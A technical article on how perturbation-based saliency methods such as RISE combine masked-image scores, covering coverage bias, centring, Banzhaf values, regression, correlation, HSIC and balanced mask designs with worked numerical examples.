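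### Centring the scores first

A simpler step achieves much of this. Subtract the mean score from every score, then form the raw sum as usual:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - \mu)\, M_i(x) = S(x) - \mu \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(x).$$

This is the deviation part of the raw sum. The right-hand form shows that a program can centre a finished map if it has kept the mean score and the sum of the masks. In the five-mask sample, the centred sums are 0.03, 0.18, −0.09 and −0.06.

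These values grow with the number of masks, so they have no natural unit. Dividing them by $Np(1-p)$ puts them on the scale of the score and gives the same result as applying the formula of Hatakeyama and colleagues to centred scores. Because the centred scores add up to zero, the $p$ in $M_i(x) - p$ has no effect, and coverage no longer adds a separate error.

| Pixel | Exact difference | Nominal $p$ | Observed averages | Centred sum | Centred sum ÷ $Np(1-p)$ |
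|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.32 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| C | 0 | 0.96 | −0.1125 | −0.09 | −0.072 |
| D | 0 | −1.08 | −0.075 | −0.06 | −0.048 |

For binary masks, centring and the observed averages are closely related:

$$S_c(x) = N\,\rho(x)\,\big(1 - \rho(x)\big)\,\bar\Delta(x).$$

The two maps always agree on the sign. The factor $\rho(1-\rho)$ is largest when half the masks show the pixel and falls to zero when all or none do. Centring therefore pulls the least reliable values towards zero and needs no special rule for pixels that are always shown or always hidden. With random masks, coverage is close to $p$ everywhere, so the two maps are nearly the same and centring is more convenient.

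The factor is a problem when coverage is unequal by design. With the sliding windows considered earlier, 64 of the 441 windows show a central pixel and only one shows a corner pixel. If both pixels have the same observed difference, the centred sum is about 55 times as large at the centre as at the corner. Centring keeps irrelevant pixels from scoring higher because of coverage, but relevant pixels still score higher when their visibility varies more. Observed averages are the better choice for masks like these, even though the corner's value will be noisy.

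### A link to voting power

At $p = 0.5$, with each pixel masked independently, the visible-minus-hidden difference is a quantity that game theorists have studied since the 1960s. A cooperative game assigns a value to every group of players, called a coalition, and asks how much each player contributes. Here the players are the $d$ pixels, a coalition is the set $S$ of visible pixels, and its value $u(S)$ is the model's score. The Banzhaf value of player $i$ is

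$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big],$$

the average change when $i$ joins a coalition of the others, with every such coalition counted equally. It generalizes an index of how much power a voter has. At $p = 0.5$ all patterns of the other pixels are equally likely, so the paired sum in the proof above becomes exactly this average.

Covert and colleagues noticed that RISE, though not motivated by game theory, computes one of the two terms in the Banzhaf value. It averages the values of the coalitions that include a player but doesn't subtract the average for coalitions without that player. Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction subtracts this second average. Their proposition about irrelevant pixels is then a standard property in game theory, the dummy axiom, which requires that a player who never changes any coalition's value receives zero.

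Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values need not add up to the difference between the scores of the full image and the fully masked one. Suppose the four-pixel model adds its 0.15 only if B, C and D are all visible. Each of the three then matters only when the other two are visible, which happens a quarter of the time, so each has a Banzhaf value of 0.0375. These values add up to 0.1125 rather than 0.15, while the Shapley values are 0.05 each. A debiased map therefore doesn't divide the score into shares, and adding up its values over a region doesn't give the effect of hiding that region.

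Linear regression also gives the Banzhaf values. If we fit a linear model of the score, with a constant and one coefficient per pixel, to all possible masks with equal weight, the least-squares pixel coefficients are the Banzhaf values. For the original four-pixel model, the fit gives a constant of 0.80 and coefficients of 0, 0.15, 0 and 0. Covert and colleagues use this result to relate the Banzhaf value to LIME, which fits the same kind of model to a weighted sample of masks.

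With other values of $p$, the difference is still an average of the changes a pixel makes, but it gives more weight to small coalitions when $p$ is low and to large ones when $p$ is high. Varying $p$ can therefore help distinguish a model that adds 0.15 if B or C is visible from one that requires both, which RISE could not do in the earlier example. At $p = 0.5$, B and C each get 0.075 in both models. At $p = 0.1$, they each get 0.135 in the "or" model, where B matters whenever C is hidden, but only 0.015 in the "and" model. At $p = 0.9$, these two values are swapped.

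The Banzhaf value is a rescaled RISE average at $p = 0.5$, so both should rank pixels identically. But in Covert and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, with hidden pixels set to zero, the Banzhaf value did worse than RISE on both insertion (0.176 against 0.131) and deletion (5.636 against 9.508). If both used masks with $p = 0.5$, the formulas cannot explain the gap, so it must come from the sampling. This suggests that the errors in estimating these values on 784 pixels can be larger than the differences between methods that such a test is meant to detect.

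### Later uses

*BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) defines importance as the visible-minus-hidden difference. It improves an existing map with a statistical model that assumes neighbouring pixels have similar importance. It repeatedly picks a square where its current estimate is high or uncertain, tests that square and updates the map. To test a square, BOREx takes the score with only that square visible and subtracts the score with only that square hidden. An earlier method of this type measured the drop in score from hiding the square.

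Subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden helps with overdetermined images, such as a photograph of several goldfish. Hiding one fish barely changes the score, so the earlier method produced nearly the same value everywhere. Showing a single fish gives a higher score than showing a patch of water, and BOREx's map highlighted the fish. On PASCAL VOC photographs, leaving out the flipped masks made BOREx's maps significantly worse on insertion, deletion and agreement with the annotated objects.

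However, the measurement does not estimate the difference as closely as Kikuchi and colleagues suggest, because flipping the mask changes every pixel, not just those in the square. In the four-pixel model with squares of one pixel, B gets 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, which is correct. A gets 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, because B is hidden when only A is visible. With random masks at $p = 0.5$, the effects of other pixels would average out, but with a small square, the pixels outside it are always hidden when the square is visible and visible when it is hidden. BOREx's measurements can still rank regions well, but they may not give zero to pixels that have no effect, which the definition was supposed to ensure.

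In the xaitk-saliency package, the scoring component subtracts the offset only if the user sets its `p1` option. *RISEStack*, which combines mask generation and scoring, subtracts it by default, using the same probability that generated the masks. This prevents a mismatch between the two values, which is an easy mistake to make when entering them by hand. If a user entered 0.4 in the formula for masks drawn with $p = 0.5$, every irrelevant pixel in the four-pixel model would get about 0.36 instead of zero.

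Microsoft's *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise* implements D-RISE, an adaptation of RISE to object detectors. It draws binary masks from a 16 by 16 grid and scores each one by how closely any object detected in the masked image matches the original detection. By default, it then subtracts the average score times the sum of the masks. This is the centring step above, and it removes the coverage term that the nominal formula leaves in. The code then rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. In the five-mask sample, B would be 1, A 0.44, D 0.11 and C 0, and a pixel with a centred sum of zero would appear as 0.33. Rescaling preserves the ranking that centring produced, but the user can no longer tell which value was originally zero.

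## Separating a pixel's effect from what is visible with it

In the five-mask sample, dividing by coverage leaves pixel A at 0.875 and pixel D at 0.80, although neither affects the score. A is higher because one of the two masks that show it also shows B, while D's only mask hides B. Each mask scores 0.80, plus 0.15 if it shows B, so the average for an irrelevant pixel is

$$0.80 + 0.15 \times (\text{share of its masks that also show B}).$$

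That share is 1/2 for A, 1/4 for C and 0 for D, which accounts for all three averages.

Equal coverage doesn't prevent this error. Suppose the program draws the masks 1100 and 0011 twice each. Every pixel is then visible in half of the masks, so dividing by coverage cannot change the ranking. A and B both average 0.95, while C and D both average 0.80. A ties with B because no mask shows one without the other.

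### Saliency misattribution

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, calls this effect "saliency misattribution" and demonstrates it on an image of a dog and a cat. One cell of the mask grid contains the dog, another the cat, and a third nothing relevant. In the map for "dog", the irrelevant cell looked more and more like the dog cell as the probability $p$ of showing each cell rose to 0.9. The cat cell stayed dark because showing the cat lowers the probability of "dog". The demonstration uses heat maps and does not measure the size of the effect.

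Suppose the probability of "dog" is 1 when the dog is visible and the cat is hidden, 0.5 when both are visible, and 0 when the dog is hidden. The exact RISE values are $1 - p/2$ for the dog cell, $p - p^2/2$ for the irrelevant cell and $p/2$ for the cat cell.

| $p$ | Dog | Irrelevant | Cat | Irrelevant, after rescaling to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
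| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The irrelevant cell grows brighter, as in the heat maps, even though its visible-minus-hidden difference is zero at every $p$. It looks brighter because the cat's difference, $-p/2$, becomes more negative as $p$ grows, and rescaling sets the lowest value to 0. These are exact averages over all masks, so the brightening cannot come from a finite sample that happened to show the cell together with the dog. At least part of what Sakowicz calls misattribution may therefore come from the background level and the display.

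Sakowicz recommends keeping $p$ between 0.2 and 0.5. At high $p$, a map for "bull mastiff" was dark over the dog's eyes and snout, which are also evidence for other short-faced breeds, Shih-Tzu and Pug. When most of the image is visible, features that several classes share can lower the explained class's probability, even if people would consider those features essential to recognizing the animal.

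Sakowicz also writes that misattribution decreases as the number of masks approaches infinity. This is true when pixels are visible together by chance, but masks built from a grid also show neighbouring pixels together by design.

### How far importance spreads

Suppose the model adds up pixel effects, so that $f = b + \sum_y w_y M_y$, where $M_y$ is the mask value at pixel $y$ and $w_y$ is that pixel's effect. For binary masks, the visible-minus-hidden difference at pixel $x$ is

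$$\Delta(x) = \sum_y w_y \big(\mathbb{E}[M_y \mid M_x = 1] - \mathbb{E}[M_y \mid M_x = 0]\big).$$

The constant $b$ cancels. Each bracket measures how much more often $y$ is visible when $x$ is visible than when $x$ is hidden. To rewrite it, let $\rho$ be the coverage of $x$, and call the two conditional means $e_1$ and $e_0$. The overall mean of $M_y$ is $\rho e_1 + (1-\rho)e_0$, and the mean of $M_x M_y$ is $\rho e_1$. Hence

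$$\mathrm{Cov}(M_x, M_y) = \rho e_1 - \rho\big[\rho e_1 + (1-\rho)e_0\big] = \rho(1-\rho)(e_1 - e_0).$$

Since $\rho(1-\rho)$ is the variance of $M_x$,

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_y w_y\, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M_x, M_y)}{\mathrm{Var}(M_x)}.$$

A pixel receives its own full effect plus a share, possibly negative, of the effect of every other pixel whose visibility is correlated with its own. In the five-mask sample, B is visible in 1/2 of the masks that show A and 1/3 of those that hide it, so A receives 1/6 of B's effect, or 0.025. C receives −3/4 of B's effect and D receives −1/2, or −0.1125 and −0.075, which are the errors that remained after subtracting the observed averages. For this model, all the remaining error comes from joint visibility.

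With $N$ independent binary masks, the shares vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 14% for 50 masks and 1.6% for 4,000. The errors from several relevant pixels accumulate. If 20 independently masked cells have equal effects, an irrelevant cell's error is typically about 7% of one cell's effect, even with 4,000 masks.

The shares that come from the grid don't shrink. With unshifted binary cells, as in the earlier example, every pixel gets the total effect of its cell. RISE's interpolation and random shifts replace the sharp cell boundary with a gradual one. If two pixels on the same row are $t$ cell widths apart, averaging over the shifts gives a share of approximately

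$$k(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}t^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}t^3 & 0 \le t \le 1, \\ \tfrac{1}{4}(2 - t)^3 & 1 \le t \le 2, \\ 0 & t \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

This holds away from the image edges, with the variance of the interpolated mask value in the denominator. For pixels that differ in both row and column, the horizontal and vertical shares multiply. In RISE's standard setting, a cell is 32 pixels wide.

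| Distance along a row | Share of the effect received |
|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.92 |
| 16 pixels | 0.72 |
| 32 pixels | 0.25 |
| 48 pixels | 0.03 |
| 64 pixels or more | 0 |

The share falls to one half about 23 pixels away, so a single relevant pixel appears as a blob somewhat wider than a cell. Using more masks smooths the blob but does not shrink it.

The blur can move the peak of the map. Suppose only two spots matter, 32 pixels apart on the same row, each with effect $w$. Each gets its own effect plus a quarter of the other's, or $1.25w$. The irrelevant point halfway between them gets $0.72w$ from each, or about $1.44w$, so it's the brightest point in the map. If the spots are 48 pixels apart, each gets $1.03w$ and the midpoint gets $0.95w$, so the map has two peaks.

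Smaller cells reduce the blur, but they need more masks and divide features. Sakowicz calls this division "feature slicing" and illustrates it with a photograph of several goldfish and a hand-made mesh that put each fish in its own cell. Adding a cell border through the most prominent fish lowered its importance, and the fish that had been second became the brightest in the map. The additive formula cannot describe this, because half a fish contributes less than half as much as a whole fish.

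### The size of the mask

When masks vary in size, even distant pixels tend to be visible together, because a large mask shows more of the whole image. Suppose half of the masks show each pixel with probability 0.25 and the other half with probability 0.75, independently within each mask. Coverage is 0.5 everywhere. But if A is visible, the mask is probably large, and B is visible with probability 0.625. If A is hidden, the probability that B is visible falls to 0.375. A, C and D each receive a quarter of B's effect, or 0.0375, however far they are from B.

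The division by mask size that Sattarzadeh and colleagues use is a response to this problem. Their method, SISE, takes its masks from a CNN's feature maps and computes

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, \frac{M_i(x)}{\sum_z M_i(z)}.$$

Each mask now divides its score among the pixels it shows, instead of giving each the full score. This also favours smaller features.

For example, one mask might show only a ten-pixel object and score 0.90, while another shows the object plus 90 background pixels and scores 0.95. In the raw sum, an object pixel gets 1.85 and a background pixel 0.95. Dividing by size gives 0.0995 and 0.0095, which increases the ratio between them from 1.9 to 10.5. Dividing by coverage instead gives 0.925 for the object and 0.95 for the background, wrongly ranking the background higher because its pixels appear only in the higher-scoring mask.

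So dividing by size can help where dividing by coverage fails, but it can't replace dividing by coverage, because C still scores highest in the five-mask sample. The mean score given that a pixel is visible differs from the mean of score times mask value by a factor of the pixel's coverage, which varies between pixels when masks come from feature maps. Sattarzadeh and colleagues treat the two means as equivalent, which may be why Xie and colleagues cite their work as a correction for coverage.

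A program can use both divisors by weighting each mask's score by one over the mask's size, then dividing each pixel's total by the sum of the weights at that pixel. For the five-mask sample, this gives 0.875, 0.95, 0.83 and 0.80, so B ranks first. In the example with the object and background, however, the background still ranks above the object, 0.95 to 0.90.

Giving every mask the same size removes the problem at its source. If masks show a random set of $k$ out of $n$ patches, showing one patch leaves slightly less room for the others, and each patch receives a share of $-1/(n-1)$ of every other patch's effect. With two of the four pixels visible, B gets 0.15 and the other three get −0.05. With 98 of 196 patches, as in the transformer method of Englebert and colleagues, the share would be only −0.005. For an additive model this doesn't change the ranking, since the formula simplifies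 to

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{n}{n-1}\,w_x - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_y w_y.$$

But Englebert and colleagues choose their patches from activation patterns rather than at random, so two patches with similar activations will tend to appear in the same masks. Keeping the size fixed doesn't separate their effects.

### Fitting all the pixels at once

Averaging examines one pixel at a time. Linear regression instead looks for one set of pixel effects that accounts for all the scores together:

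$$f_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_x \beta_x M_i(x).$$

The five-mask sample gives five equations:

- $\beta_0 + \beta_A + \beta_B = 0.95$
- $\beta_0 + \beta_B + \beta_C = 0.95$
- $\beta_0 + \beta_C + \beta_D = 0.80$
- $\beta_0 + \beta_A + \beta_C = 0.80$
- $\beta_0 + \beta_C = 0.80$

Subtracting the last equation from the fourth gives $\beta_A = 0$, and subtracting it from the third gives $\beta_D = 0$. The first two then give $\beta_C = 0$, so $\beta_0 = 0.80$ and $\beta_B = 0.15$. The importance map is 0, 0.15, 0, 0, which is exactly right, although the raw sum over the same masks ranked C first.

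Regression succeeds here because it reverses the blur. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix whose entries are the covariances between the mask values of each pair of pixels, and let $c$ be the list of covariances between the score and each pixel's mask value. In an additive model, $c = \Sigma w$. The visible-minus-hidden difference divides each entry of $c$ by that pixel's own variance, which ignores every other entry of $\Sigma$. Least squares uses the whole matrix:

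$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}c = w.$$

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which fits one effect per superpixel. *GLIME* (2023) gives its objective as

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(z)\,(f(z) - v^\top z)^2\big] + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is a list of zeros and ones for the superpixels, drawn uniformly, $v$ contains their importance values, and $\pi$ gives more weight to masks that hide less of the image. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes large coefficients, a technique called ridge regression. According to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), ridge regression is the default in LIME's image version.

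This objective has no separate constant, so the pixel coefficients have to account for any constant in the model. For the four-pixel model, whose constant is 0.80, an equally weighted fit to all 16 masks gives 0.32, 0.47, 0.32 and 0.32. B's coefficient is still 0.15 higher than the others, but the irrelevant pixels get 0.32 instead of the zero they would get if the fit included a constant.

Regression on superpixels finds the effect of each region as a whole. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that if the model is linear and the fill is black, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the pixel value, and does not depend on the weighting $\pi$. A superpixel that is already black therefore gets a coefficient of zero, even if the model has large coefficients there.

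KernelSHAP fits the same additive formula with weights that favour very small and very large masks. It also requires the fit to match the scores of the full image and the fully hidden one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this regression computes the exact Shapley values. The weights affect the result only when pixels interact. Equal weights then give Banzhaf values, which can differ from Shapley values. Covert and colleagues show that several other attribution methods can also be written as LIME-type regressions.

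### Where regression fails

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, each with an unknown effect, but a typical RISE run produces only 4,000 scores. Infinitely many importance maps therefore fit the scores equally well. For this reason, regression methods use superpixels or patches instead of single pixels. With 49 patches, they estimate only 50 coefficients, including the constant.

Even with enough masks, the fit can't reliably separate the effects of neighbouring pixels that are nearly always visible together. If two pixels' mask values have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of each coefficient is $1/\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times what it would be with independent masks. Two adjacent pixels in RISE's interpolated masks have a correlation of about 0.9986, which makes the standard error nearly 19 times as large. The fit might assign one pixel a large positive effect and its neighbour a large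 negative one when both effects are small, although the sum of the two estimates would still be reliable.

If A and B always have the same mask value, any pair of coefficients that adds up to 0.15 fits equally well. Ridge regression splits the effect evenly, giving each pixel slightly less than 0.075. This is a sensible compromise, but it assigns almost half of B's effect to A, which is irrelevant. No method of combining scores can separate the two pixels' effects unless some masks give A and B different values.

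Interactions cause a different kind of error. Suppose the score increases by 0.15 only if B and C are both visible, and the program draws the same five masks. The equations give 0.15 for B, 0.15 for C and a constant of 0.65. These values fit all five scores exactly, but they predict 0.65 for a fully hidden image, which the model actually scores 0.80. If the score instead increases when at least one of B and C is visible, every mask in the sample scores 0.95, so the fit is again exact and every pixel gets zero.

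When there are more masks than coefficients, the size of the regression's errors can reveal interactions between pixels. In both versions, the additive formula fitted to all 16 masks explains only two-thirds of the variance in the scores. This doesn't identify which pixels interact, but a map of averages would give no sign of interactions.

For some purposes, it's better to search for a set of regions directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, point out that scoring regions one step at a time can miss evidence that works only in combination. Their method, TRACE, draws masks that show exactly $k$ regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round. It returns the best mask found in any round. In one example, where a model that answers questions about images had wrongly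 answered "yes", starting the ranking from a set found this way, instead of adding one region at a time throughout, raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

### Correlation with the score

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, use correlation to explain systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Such a system computes a list of numbers for each face, measures the similarity of the two lists, and declares a match if it exceeds a threshold. Their method, CorrRISE, masks one face, leaves the other intact and records the similarity. It then calculates the Pearson correlation between the scores and the mask values at each pixel:

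$$r(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, M_x)}{\mathrm{sd}(f)\,\mathrm{sd}(M_x)}.$$

Positive values mark regions the model treats as similar, and negative values mark those it treats as dissimilar. The method masks only one face at a time because the system may match two unrelated faces when both are masked. It uses 500 masks by default, each with ten patches of 30 by 30 pixels, on images of 112 by 112 pixels.

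Correlation improves on an earlier method from the same group. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) sums the masks weighted by their raw similarity scores, which is open to coverage bias when two photographs match well and most scores are high. Correlation subtracts the mean mask value and the mean score, so a high average score adds nothing to the map. It also needs no nominal probability.

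Correlation lies between two earlier corrections, the centred sum and the visible-minus-hidden difference. The centred sum is proportional to the covariance, and the visible-minus-hidden difference divides that covariance by the variance of the mask value. Correlation divides it by the standard deviation instead. If two pixels have the same visible-minus-hidden difference, correlation gives a higher value to the one whose visibility varies more, but the gap is smaller than in the centred sum. With the earlier sliding window, the centre exceeds the corner by a factor of 7.4 rather than 55. In return, the noise is roughly even across the map. With 500 independent masks, an irrelevant pixel's correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.045, unless the pixel is almost always visible or almost always hidden.

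In the five-mask sample, the correlations are 0.17 for A, 1 for B, −0.61 for C and −0.41 for D. Lu and colleagues split the map at zero, so every pixel with a nonzero value goes into either the similarity map or the dissimilarity map. The irrelevant pixels C and D would therefore appear as evidence of dissimilarity. A threshold based on the expected noise would avoid some of these false positives.

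Correlation is insensitive to the size of an effect. If B raised the score by 0.0015 instead of 0.15, the correlations would be identical, because the covariance and the standard deviation of the scores would shrink by the same factor. A map can therefore have strong values even when masking barely changes the model's output. The blur also remains, since the numerator is still the covariance. A patch of 30 pixels covers more than a quarter of the width of the face image.

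Intermediate mask values pose another problem, because correlation measures only how well a straight line fits the relation between a pixel's mask value and the score. Sakowicz tested 50 ImageNet photographs and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for 90% of them to be classified correctly. A pixel may therefore have nearly its full effect at a mask value of 0.4. This may help explain a result in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024), a follow-up on CorrRISE, where binary masks worked better than masks with random, interpolated or Gaussian values.

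### Measuring dependence with HSIC

A region can influence the score without changing the score's mean. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, try to capture this with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures any kind of statistical dependence between two quantities. With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent.

They divide the image into 7 by 7 patches and show each with probability 0.5. For every pair of masks, the method asks whether the patch was in the same state in both and how similar the two scores were. If masks that agree on the patch also tend to have similar scores, HSIC is high. A function called a kernel measures the similarity of two scores:

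$$l(y, y') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y - y')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how far apart two scores must be to count as different. Let $Y_1$ be a score drawn at random from the masks that show the patch and $Y_0$ one from those that hide it, with $Y_1'$ and $Y_0'$ as independent second draws. For the patch kernel of Novello and colleagues, the definition simplifies to

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \tfrac{1}{8}\Big(\mathbb{E}[l(Y_1, Y_1')] + \mathbb{E}[l(Y_0, Y_0')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[l(Y_1, Y_0)]\Big).$$

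This expression compares the whole distribution of scores when the patch is visible with the distribution when it is hidden. If we replaced the kernel with the product $yy'$, the expression would equal $\Delta^2/8$, where $\Delta$ is the visible-minus-hidden difference.

For example, suppose the score is always 0.875 when A is visible, but is 0.80 or 0.95, depending on B, when A is hidden. The mean is 0.875 whether A is visible or hidden, so $\Delta(A)$ is zero, while HSIC is positive. How clearly HSIC detects A depends on the bandwidth. With $\sigma = 0.075$, A's HSIC is about a fifth of B's in the original four-pixel model. With $\sigma = 0.875$, it is about 1/700 of B's. Novello and colleagues set the bandwidth to the median of the output. If most scores are high and close together, HSIC will then be almost the same as the squared difference and will miss most effects that don't change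 the mean.

HSIC has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a patch that lowers the score from one that raises it. The following table compares the methods on the five-mask sample, and its last column gives HSIC relative to its value for B.

| Pixel | True effect | Visible minus hidden | Regression | Correlation | HSIC ÷ HSIC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
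| C | 0 | −0.1125 | 0 | −0.61 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | −0.075 | 0 | −0.41 | 0.11 |

C comes second with HSIC because its negative association with the score, which arose by chance, counts as dependence.

HSIC for single patches can also miss effects that depend purely on how two patches interact. If the score rises only when exactly one of B and C is visible, the scores have the same distribution whether B is visible or hidden, so B gets zero. Novello and colleagues therefore add a measure for pairs, which is the HSIC of the two patches together minus the HSIC of each alone. Because of the patch kernel they chose, and because each patch is visible half the time, this subtraction leaves only the interaction. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, and all of them can be tested without running the model again. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers had a value of 9.2,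 higher than the 8.2 for the most important single patch, which covered the eye and forehead. Novello and colleagues picked such examples by hand, since many images showed no significant interactions.

Their comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images suggests that undoing the blur doesn't automatically produce a better score. These are the results for ResNet50, where low deletion and high insertion scores are better:

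| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 |

Both regression methods did worse than RISE on both measures, although regression is exact for additive models. The methods also differ in their masks and regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combining step. Novello and colleagues suggest that RISE scores best on insertion because its maps are more spread out, so restoring pixels in order of importance also brings back useful secondary information near the main features. If so, some of the blur that regression is meant to remove raises the insertion score.

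## Choosing masks that cover pixels evenly

The corrections so far work on scores already collected. A program can also prevent coverage bias before it computes any scores by choosing masks that show every pixel equally often.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

The complement of a mask $M$ is $1 - M$, which swaps the shown and hidden pixels. The two mask values at each pixel add up to 1, so if a program scores both masks, every pixel has a coverage of exactly one half. This also holds for soft masks, where a value of 0.3 becomes 0.7 in the complement.

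Adding the complements to the five-mask sample gives ten masks:

| Mask | Score | Complement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0.95 | 0011 | 0.80 |
| 0110 | 0.95 | 1001 | 0.80 |
| 0011 | 0.80 | 1100 | 0.95 |
| 1010 | 0.80 | 0101 | 0.95 |
| 0010 | 0.80 | 1101 | 0.95 |

The raw sums are now 4.45 for A, 4.75 for B, 4.15 for C and 4.30 for D. B ranks first without any division, and C falls from first to last.

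To see why, let $g_i$ be the score of the complement of mask $i$. The raw sum over all the pairs is

$$S(x) = \sum_i \big[f_i M_i(x) + g_i\,(1 - M_i(x))\big] = \sum_i g_i + \sum_i (f_i - g_i)\,M_i(x).$$

The first sum on the right is the same at every pixel, so the ranking of pixels depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair, not on their mean.

The irrelevant pixels still differ from one another, because pairing doesn't control which pixels appear together. B is visible in three of the five masks that show A but in only one of the five that show C.

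Complements also use up model runs. Let $N$ be the total number of masks, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scores, and $r$ the correlation between a mask's score and its complement's. For a pixel with no effect, the visible-minus-hidden difference then has variance

$$\frac{4\sigma^2(1 - r)}{N}.$$

With $N$ independent masks and observed averages, the variance is about $4\sigma^2/N$. Pairing is therefore more precise than correcting for coverage afterwards only if $r$ is positive. In the four-pixel model, exactly one mask in each pair shows B, so $r$ is −1 and pairing doubles the variance. In the earlier model with seven sufficient patches, $r$ is almost zero and the two approaches are about equally precise.

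Pairing each mask with its complement works best at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.1$, the masks show about 10% of the image and their complements about 90%. Because the sample mixes these two sizes, each pixel's importance includes 64% of the effect of every other pixel, however far apart they are.

### Pairing in Shapley-value estimation

Pairing is well established for estimating Shapley values. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed it for the regression method described in the previous section. They proved that pairing lowers the variance of an unbiased variant of the method for models that meet a certain condition, even after counting the extra model runs. They could not derive a comparable condition for the original method, but pairing improved it similarly in their experiments. *Shapley Values* (2025) has since proved that pairing also helps the original method, and reports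 very accurate estimates from 256 samples in a worked example.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) uses six features to illustrate pairing. If the program draws the set containing features 1 and 2, it also includes the set containing 3, 4, 5 and 6. It only has to sample sets of one, two or three features, since the complements supply the larger ones. Sets of three need care because their complements also contain three features. Pairing is the default in shapr, a package for computing Shapley values in R and Python.

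Part of the benefit comes from interactions between two pixels, which pairing turns into additive effects:

$$M(B)\,M(C) - \big(1 - M(B)\big)\big(1 - M(C)\big) = M(B) + M(C) - 1.$$

Regression on the original five masks failed both when the extra 0.15 required B and C together and when either one was enough. With the complements added, an equally weighted fit gives the exact Banzhaf values in both cases, which are 0.075 each for B and C and zero for the other pixels. Interactions among three or more pixels don't cancel completely.

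*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) attributes the lower variance to a negative correlation between the two scores in a pair. But for a map made by averaging, the formula above implies that a negative correlation makes pairing less useful.

Shapley estimation also has a form of coverage bias. *shapr* (2025) explains that two sets of the same size can get different weights because the program happened to draw one more often. The package corrects this by basing each set's weight on its nominal probability and on the condition that the program drew it at least once. This correction would make almost no difference to RISE, whose 7 by 7 grid has so many patterns that repeats hardly ever occur.

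Few image methods have adopted pairing. The closest is BOREx, in which Kikuchi and colleagues score each square against its complement, though not to balance coverage. RISE draws its masks independently, and neither ViT-CX nor TIS adds complements. Pairing would suit TIS well, because the complement of a mask with 98 of 196 patches also has 98. Englebert and colleagues could use 512 patterns and their complements, which would still take 1,024 model runs and would include every patch in exactly 512 masks.

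### Balanced designs and image borders

A program can also balance coverage without complements. For each grid cell, it makes a list of $N/2$ ones and $N/2$ zeros, shuffles the list, and uses the $i$-th entry for mask $i$. Every cell is then visible in exactly half the masks. RISE's random shifts would upset this balance slightly, since each mask moves by a different amount. Using complements, with each one shifted by the same amount as its mask, keeps the balance exact.

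A stricter design also balances pairs of pixels. There are six ways to show two of the four pixels A, B, C and D. If a program uses all six masks, each pixel appears three times and each pair appears once. The raw sums are 2.55, 2.85, 2.55 and 2.55, so the irrelevant pixels tie exactly. This takes six model runs instead of the 16 needed for the exact RISE map.

Statisticians have used designs of this kind since the 1940s, but RISE, ViT-CX and TIS use nothing similar. For 49 cells, a Plackett–Burman design needs only 52 masks. For any two cells, the four combinations of visible and hidden each occur 13 times, so simple averages recover each cell's effect exactly if the model is additive. Adding the 52 complements also protects the averages from interactions between two cells. To keep RISE's shifts, a program could repeat all 104 masks at 38 different offsets, for 3,952 runs.

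Sakowicz tested a generator that shows the same number of cells in every mask. Some cells can still be shown more often than others, because the generator chooses the cells in each mask without regard to the other masks. On a 7 by 7 grid, it took 5.7 milliseconds to make 1,000 patterns, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for RISE's generator, but both times are trivial compared with the time it takes to run the model.

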